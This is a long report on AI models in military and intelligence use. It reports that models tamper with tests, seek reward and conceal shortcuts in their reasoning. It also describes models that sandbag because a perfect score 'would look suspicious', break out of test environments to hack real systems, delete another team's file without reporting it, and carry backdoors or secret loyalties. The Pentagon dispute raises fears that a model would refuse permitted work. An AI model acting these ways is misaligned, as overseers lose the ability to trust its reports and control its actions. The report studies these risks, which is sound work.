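Bad advice from a model may stop a novice attacker, but it also endangers the officials and soldiers who depend on the same technology. Suppose a brigade commander relies on a model's assessment that a bridge is undefended, and the first soldiers to cross come under fire. At least four faults could have produced that assessment, and fixing one may leave the others in place.

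### Four causes of one wrong answer

| Fault | What went wrong at the bridge | How staff could check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The model misread the date on an old picture | Ask again with the date clearly marked |
| Flattery | The commander had written that the bridge was probably empty, and the model agreed | Ask again with the opposite opinion |
| Manipulation | The enemy planted a false report of a withdrawal | Trace the report to its source, or ask again without it |
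| Misalignment | In training, confident assessments had scored well whether or not they were true | Look for cases where a high score and a true answer come apart |

Errors in military systems long predate language models. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes two involving the Patriot missile system. In 1991 a timing fault kept a battery from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can trace a fault in conventional software through its written rules, but a large AI model has up to trillions of learned numbers instead, and nobody can find the cause of an error by reading them.

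Models flatter users partly because they are trained on people's preferences, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. An official's opinion can be real evidence, so a small change in the answer may be reasonable. But if a model, given the same file, puts the chance of an attack at 30% for a sceptical minister and 60% for a worried one, its estimates mostly reflect the ministers' own views.

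A more capable model makes fewer plain errors, but if it is misaligned and has learned to pick the wrong targets, greater ability makes it better at finding them. Anthropic also distinguishes a model that misses a harm from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead, because the two need different safeguards. Its researchers found cases in which models covertly sabotaged AI research they objected to.

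### How training rewards the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning uses a grader, a program or model that scores each attempt, and rewards whatever the grader accepts. The grader can't reward behavior that the developers wanted but forgot to check for.

Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a hard programming problem. Fifteen honest attempts fail, and one passes by tampering with the tests. Under DeepSeek's scoring formula, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9. When four of sixteen attempts succeed, each successful attempt gets only about +1.7. The formula therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, whether or not they involve cheating.

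Human graders can be fooled too. CNAS describes a robotic arm meant to learn to grasp objects from human feedback. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

A model can pick up a trick like that without any notion of a grader. Reward-seeking is broader: the model works out what the grader wants and acts on it. Such a model behaves perfectly as long as the grader and the developers want the same thing, which makes the tendency hard to measure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what models believed:

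1. They wrote artificial articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish without it. The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, with about 300 attempts in each condition:

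| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Simply telling the model what the grader wants would have been a weaker test, because capable models often suspect a trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, also describes a check on the method. The researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

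The o3 versions had no safety training, so they weren't the product OpenAI released. The trend also varied between tasks. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The study is good evidence that training for ability can produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't measure how common the tendency is in the models agencies use now.

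### The analyst who pleases a leader

A reward-seeking model can distort intelligence analysis by telling its users what they want to hear, a problem intelligence services already know from human analysts. If a president promotes analysts who predict victory, other analysts notice, and soon almost every report the president reads predicts victory. With both analysts and models, the distortion is worst on questions that nobody can check, and it stays hidden as long as the favored answer happens to be right.

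The comparison is imperfect because an analyst tries to please the leader who reads the report, while a model learned from graders in training, many of them software. The model might give a minister unwelcome news and still fill the report with unnecessary citations because graders rewarded citations in training. An analyst who shades a report also usually knows what the evidence supports, and may later tell a colleague or an inquiry. A model can also carry the same tendency into every agency that uses it, whereas one ambitious analyst distorts the work of a single desk.

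The model is in one respect easier to investigate than a human analyst, because investigators can make two copies of it, give them opposite beliefs about the president, and compare the results.

### Planted reports and poisoned training data

An adversary can plant false material where a model will read it, such as a report of a withdrawal that never happened or a web page with hidden instructions. Models handled contradictory reports badly in the WARBENCH planning tests. The damage depends on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries can mislead a reader, but an agent that reads outside documents and can also send messages or change files may act on the planted material before anyone notices.

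Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants material in the data a model learns from. This could give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. CNAS cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models with backdoors. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour persisted through further safety training, including training designed to provoke it.

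Testers have little chance of finding a trigger by luck. A code of eight random letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million a day would take more than 7,000 years. A trigger could also be an ordinary word. A poisoned translation model might work perfectly for years but leave out any message that names one particular general.

Anthropic's experiment shows that a backdoor can last, but its researchers controlled the training, so the experiment doesn't show that a foreign intelligence service could insert one from outside. Pro-Kremlin material has grown in Common Crawl, a common source of training data, but there is no evidence in that growth that it has changed any model's behaviour. An insider at an AI company could tamper with a model much more easily. CNAS adds that AI models also have an insider's access, because they now help write training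 data and evaluate their successors. It recommends cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove facts about its training data without handing the data over.

### When trust becomes the limit

CNAS argues that until recently agencies had little reason to worry about misalignment because models weren't good enough to be given much power. Agencies restricted what a model could read and do, and lost little by it. As models improve, agencies lose more by restricting them. An analysis model becomes more useful with access to more secrets, a planning model with a connection to command systems, and a cyber model with access to the open internet. How much agencies use a model then depends on whether they trust it with that access.

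The argument that trust has become the main limit fits cyber operations best, since the newest models can already complete attacks on simulated networks without help. It fits less well in intelligence analysis, where ability remains the limit. In November, Epoch AI's reviewers were still rejecting the leading models' research because the work wasn't good enough, and better alignment wouldn't fix all of that.

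The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That trade-off is defensible when people can undo the mistakes, such as a poor draft of a logistics plan. CNAS describes two cases where people may be unable to undo them. A model that copied itself to outside computers would be beyond its operators' control, and a misaligned model that helped build its successor could pass on its misalignment.

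### Does security work make misalignment likelier?

CNAS thinks it may, for three reasons. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an agency wants a model that keeps secrets from some users, helps deceive an enemy and sometimes helps use force. War and espionage also produce situations unlike anything in training. Finally, stories about military AI turning on its makers are common in the training data, and some evidence suggests that such stories influence how models behave.

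The point about unfamiliar situations has the best support. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. A planning model trained on exercises that the fastest plan always won could similarly learn to pursue speed. This might go unnoticed until a crisis in which rapid mobilisation provokes a war. However, unfamiliar situations also cause ordinary errors, which investigators may struggle to distinguish from misaligned goals afterwards.

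The point about authorised deception is less certain. An undercover officer can lie to a target and still file an honest report, and a model might learn to make the same distinction. Much security work, such as translation or repairing software, requires no deception. But CNAS cites research in which models that learned to cheat in training became more prone to sabotage and deception elsewhere. This didn't happen when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable. By analogy, deception might be less likely to spread to other tasks if training clearly presents it as authorised than if a model learns it as rule-breaking.

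CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether military settings change how models behave. A direct test would give the same model matching civilian and military tasks and count the violations. A second test would train one copy of a model on authorised deception and check whether it became less honest with its own operators. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that military settings change behaviour remains a reasonable hypothesis. It is much clearer that security work makes misalignment more dangerous, because even a small divergence can matter when a model has access to weapons or secrets.

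### Models outside their test environments

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had broken out of the limits set for them and acted against real systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety evaluation. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, and Britain's AISI published a report on another incident.

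Some of these cases may not be misalignment. A model that goes too far in a hacking test may be pursuing a high score against its developers' wishes, or it may be following badly written instructions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the instructions said, and note that the published reports varied in detail and rigour. Either way, the incidents are evidence of weak containment, because the barriers should have held whatever the model was trying to do.

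In the same researchers' survey of security practitioners, 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect an agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Another 48% said this depended entirely on how the system was set up. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI's disclosure, so most respondents probably didn't know of these incidents when they answered. More than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies later signed a letter warning that development could advance faster than people's ability to control the systems.

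### How people respond to machine advice

Agencies usually answer such worries by promising that a person will check the model's work. That protects them only if the person can resist automation bias. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the rejection of good machine advice. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

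Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told the advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst.

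| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, civilians switched to a wrong AI answer in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted AI more appropriately. The table partly supports this, because only the cadets paid much attention to how well tested the adviser was.

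But the cadets were also much better at the task. Guessing between the two possible answers would get 50% right, and the civilians barely did better than that, so they had good reason to accept help. The difference may therefore reflect skill at recognising aircraft as much as military training in using AI. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and no lives depended on the answers.

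More accurate tools can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, leaving errors in 2% of final decisions. If a new version is wrong only 2% of the time but reviewers relax and catch just 10% of its mistakes, 1.8% of final decisions are still wrong, even though the tool makes a fifth as many errors.

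### The ten-second signature

A commander's signature is evidence that a recommendation is sound only if the commander would have refused an unsound one. Suppose 90% of a system's target recommendations are correct:

| Reviewer | Approves correct ones | Approves wrong ones | Correct share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has time to check the evidence | 99% | 20% | 97.8% |
| Has ten seconds | 99% | 95% | 90.4% |

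An officer who signs off in ten seconds adds almost nothing to the 90% that the system achieved alone. The officer has time to see that the form is complete and the target looks like a military building, but not to open a recent satellite picture or ask who last updated the entry, which are the kinds of checks that might have prevented the Minab strike. AI errors also tend to look plausible, which makes them especially hard to catch at a glance.

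Giving reviewers more time doesn't solve every problem. Israel used a system called Lavender to search for suspected fighters in Gaza, and early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a slower reviewer who applied the same standard would have approved the same strikes.

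Before the Iran war, an American unit using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq-war targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This saves a lot of labor but also removes many people who might have noticed a mistake. Agencies could measure how well the remaining reviewers catch errors by mixing known false recommendations into exercises and counting how many they reject. They could also have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's recommendation.

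### Written reasoning as a record

A reasoning model's written steps look like an ideal audit trail, because an investigator can read why the model recommended a target. Developers can spoil that record without meaning to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's full safety report:

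| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise applied to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the model's reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, but Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

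Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. A mention of a shortcut is strong evidence that the model took one, but the absence of any mention is only weak evidence that it didn't. Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39–42% of attempts but wrote about the grader in only 30–32%.

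CNAS warns that if agencies refuse to buy any model whose reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers have an incentive to train models not to state those intentions. For investigations, the scaffold's log of the files the model opened and the commands it ran is a better record than the model's reasoning, provided the model can't edit the log.

### What testing before use can establish

Testing AI models under the same conditions can expose faults and show how the models compare. In December, the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures how often AI agents cheat, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large should influence which models an agency buys. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage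 deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. Cawley (2026) relays the view stated in the title of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

A low rate is harder to interpret. At 0.8%, an agency that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would still expect about eight cases of cheating, though ordinary work probably offers fewer temptations than the test. Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of runs. If a model completes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that:

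true failure rate < about 3 ÷ n

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, on tasks that resemble the real ones.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. In some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved more. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A measured failure rate of 1% would then mean a rate of 5% when it doesn't suspect a test:

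1% ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5%

Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

CNAS therefore recommends that agencies also test their safeguards on the assumption that the model is misaligned. A team of people gets the access the model would have, such as email or a code repository, and tries to cause harm without being caught. Agencies can run this test without working out the model's goals, and it can reveal a missing alarm before the model goes into use. But the team can try only the attacks it thinks of, and a model that is better at hacking than the team may find others.

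## Who gets access and what uses are allowed

Safeguard tests can show how much harm a model could do with a given level of access, but someone still has to decide who gets that access and what they may do with it. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over those decisions in public and in court, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose.

### Five places to set a limit

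Suppose an official wants a model to compile a file on everyone who attended a protest. Any of five decisions might prevent it:

| Decision | Who makes it | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer | Use by anyone outside a chosen group | Misuse within the group, or a rival's model |
| Contract | The developer and the agency | Uses the agency agrees to give up | A breach the developer can't see |
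| Installation on a classified network | Security officials | Models that haven't passed a security check | A harmful task on an approved model |
| User permissions | Managers | Access to files and tools a job doesn't require | An order from the manager who sets the permissions |
| Law and oversight | Legislators, judges and inspectors | Illegal uses that come to light | Secret uses, and harmful ones that are legal |

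A contract is hard to enforce once a model runs on an agency's own network. Anthropic's commercial service can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its version for national-security work, only records a risk score for each request. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't see the scores or the requests, or alter or shut down an installed copy. The company therefore had no technical way to enforce its usage policy at the Pentagon. If an official broke the policy, only the agency's own records or an outside inspector could reveal it.

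### American policy in 2026

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers".

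Thirty days is very little time for testing. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs, or 1,000 a day for a month. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic as a company before clearing it for Top Secret work.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets a broader policy for all national-security agencies. Its four aims are adopting AI quickly, adapting commercial models to agencies' needs, ensuring that systems are reliable and controllable, and holding commanders accountable for lawful use. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a model they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although agency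 heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which still permits any surveillance the law allows, possibly including the analysis of purchased data on Americans. For autonomous weapons, an important limit is a Pentagon directive on human judgment over the use of force. The memorandum required Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days. The Pentagon can therefore change some limits on its own use of AI without asking Congress.

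Trump also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had listed forbidden uses such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the new policy revokes certain Biden-era restrictions. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the new memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service. The memorandum makes commanders responsible for protecting those liberties but, like most such documents, gives citizens no right to enforce it in court.

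### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

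Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that existing law didn't account for what AI could do, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon replied that no company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call in real time to request an exception, which would be unworkable in a battle that lasts minutes. However, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and the calls would have been a way to relax a ban.

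On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the Pentagon's formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

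### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A 2010 law on sabotage of military systems by an adversary | A 2018 law on security risks in federal purchasing |
| First response | Suspended the measures in March | Refused to suspend them in April |
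| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objects that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

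The Washington judges gave the Pentagon more deference. When they refused to suspend the measures, they weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Gregory Katsas later wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

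The technical evidence supports part of each ruling. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic can't disable a copy that is already installed. It could, however, train its next model to refuse certain tasks, and the Pentagon's tests might miss this because hidden behaviour can survive safety testing. Any other developer could do the same, so the risk is a good reason to test every model and keep several suppliers, but it only weakly supports singling out one company.

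Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. News reports in April indicated that the NSA had begun using Mythos, and White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it. In June, White House limits cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta reported, and staff there lost one of the best available tools for finding software flaws.

The administration remained divided. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that a Pentagon official stood by the ban in September after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A week later, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the migration was nearly complete.

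On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

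For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of work that contractors do for it. The Pentagon can't make those contractors end all their other business with Anthropic as long as the California ruling stands. Even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

### The terms other developers accepted

In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had raised. By then the department planned to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

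OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor that had just lost the same customer, so his criticism is weak evidence about the contract.

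The main difference is whether a limit depends on current law. Suppose an agency buys phone-location records for a whole city and has a model trace everyone's movements. A ban on mass surveillance would forbid this, but a ban on unlawful surveillance would allow it if the agency's lawyers considered the purchase legal. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. That would cover the city example but wouldn't clearly cover Anthropic's other worry, a model that collects more than its user intended.

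A single developer's refusal also achieves little if the agency can buy a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic drew attention to the two uses and lost a customer by refusing, but the Pentagon still has models for classified work. A limit that Congress wrote into law would bind the agency whichever model it bought.

### Government testing and the NSA's two interests

The US government also runs a voluntary programme in which companies let officials test new models. The NSA has a key role in it, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. The June memorandum also requires the NSA to help write standard testing methods for national-security systems.

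The main worry is cyberattack. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), which summarizes an executive order from the same month, also stresses this risk. After several models broke out of their test environments in the summer, the White House and AI companies began working on secret safety measures, and lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

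Voluntary testing can start quickly, and companies may share more when they don't fear punishment. But a company can refuse to take part, or submit a model too late for the results to affect its release, and officials may be unable to stop it. The companies that volunteer may be the most careful ones, in which case the programme would miss the models that most need testing.

The NSA is well placed to judge these models because it knows how foreign services break into networks. But it also breaks into networks itself, so it has to choose between exploiting a flaw and getting it fixed, and it faces the same choice over the release of a model. If a test showed that a new model could find a type of flaw that exists in most mobile phones, the NSA staff who defend networks might want to delay the release briefly while phone makers fixed the flaw. The staff who break into networks might favour a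 long delay, so that the NSA could use the ability while rivals didn't have it.

If a unit has built its daily work around a model, its staff have a reason to play down safety problems, because reporting that the model is unsafe could lead to the unit losing its best tool.

One remedy is to give the raw test results to a second body that does no spying. Britain's AISI, for example, belongs to the science ministry, though it works with the intelligence agencies. The US Commerce Department has its own testing centre, but it also promotes American companies, which creates a different conflict of interest. Another safeguard would be to require testers to report software flaws to the maker unless someone outside the NSA approves an exception.

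### Copies beyond anyone's control

None of these arrangements binds a foreign army that downloads an open-weight model. In 2024 Reuters described a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, who had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military questions. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was intended for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce that ban.

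Reuters also found Chinese military procurement notices in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. These notices and the Chinese wargaming tests of language models are good evidence of interest, but they don't show that Chinese commanders rely on such models or that the models work well in the field. China no longer needs American models for this purpose, since its own developers publish some of the strongest open-weight ones.

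A rival that wants a closed model can try to steal its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte:

| Speed at which the thief can copy data out | Time to copy the whole model |
|---|---|
| 125 megabytes a second, a fast office connection | About 2 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days |

A developer that limits outgoing data gives its security team much more time to notice a theft. The limit doesn't help against an employee who carries a disk out of the building.

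Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, in which they ask the model many questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had done this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary heavy users. The copy is usually less capable than the original, but the copier can give it to anyone and leave out the original's safeguards.

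The June memorandum orders agencies to help willing companies protect their models, for instance by sharing intelligence on threats, helping to vet staff and securing data centres. In December DiMolfetta reported that the NSA was working with AI companies to counter foreign spying. Such help could delay rivals, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems, but it has no effect on models that developers give away.

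### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright, such as building a face database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. But the act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, which it leaves to each member country to regulate. If a country's spy agency shares its system with the police to investigate ordinary crime, the act applies to the police work. Whether a use is covered therefore depends heavily on what a government classes as national security.

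China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese developer would have little legal basis for a refusal like Anthropic's, and China's courts answer to the Communist Party. American law gives a company more room to refuse, but the company can still suffer for refusing, as Anthropic did.

### Ruling with fewer people

In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. One fear behind such calls is that AI could do work that rulers have always needed many people to do. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, and even more informers, to watch 16 million people. Staff and informers can refuse orders, leak documents or work slowly. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm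 the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

Suppose an illegal operation needs 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it:

chance of exposure = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If AI did most of the work and the operation needed only 20 people, the chance that at least one would refuse would fall to 18%. Models could read messages, identify critics and plan arrests, and armed drones could eventually replace some police and soldiers. The real figures would depend on how people influence one another, since one refusal may encourage others and fear may keep everyone from refusing.

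In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought warn that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems. The systems would serve the government normally until one person needed their help to seize power. A secret loyalty would be a kind of backdoor, and it would be as hard for testers to find as other backdoors.

One reply is that using physical force still requires people. A model can identify a dissident, but somebody has to make the arrest, guard the prison and keep the vehicles running. Models also still fail to do many office jobs in full. A government run by a handful of people is therefore unlikely soon, but surveillance needs far fewer people than policing, so it could change first.

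Dictators have stayed in power without AI, usually because enough people were loyal, afraid or well paid. But by making repression easier, AI could help a leader who has too little support today.

Others hope that AI will also strengthen the public. Journalists could search millions of government records, and courts could audit how agencies use their powers. Both uses depend on access to the records, and those of the most dangerous operations would be classified.

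Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders, just as soldiers are supposed to refuse them. But the Pentagon wants models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful operations, and a model that misjudges the law could fail troops in battle. Refusals designed by a company would also give its executives influence over the state that no voter approved. Hegseth's objection to a company veto is strong on this point, even though the Pentagon did much more in response to Anthropic than find another supplier.

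Legislators could reduce the danger without giving companies a veto. They could require agencies to get approval from several officials in separate offices for any search that covers large numbers of citizens, and to send tamper-proof logs to a court or inspector outside the agency. They could also give their own investigators models as good as the government's. These rules should be easier to enforce while agencies still depend on large staffs, because employees can report officials who ignore them.
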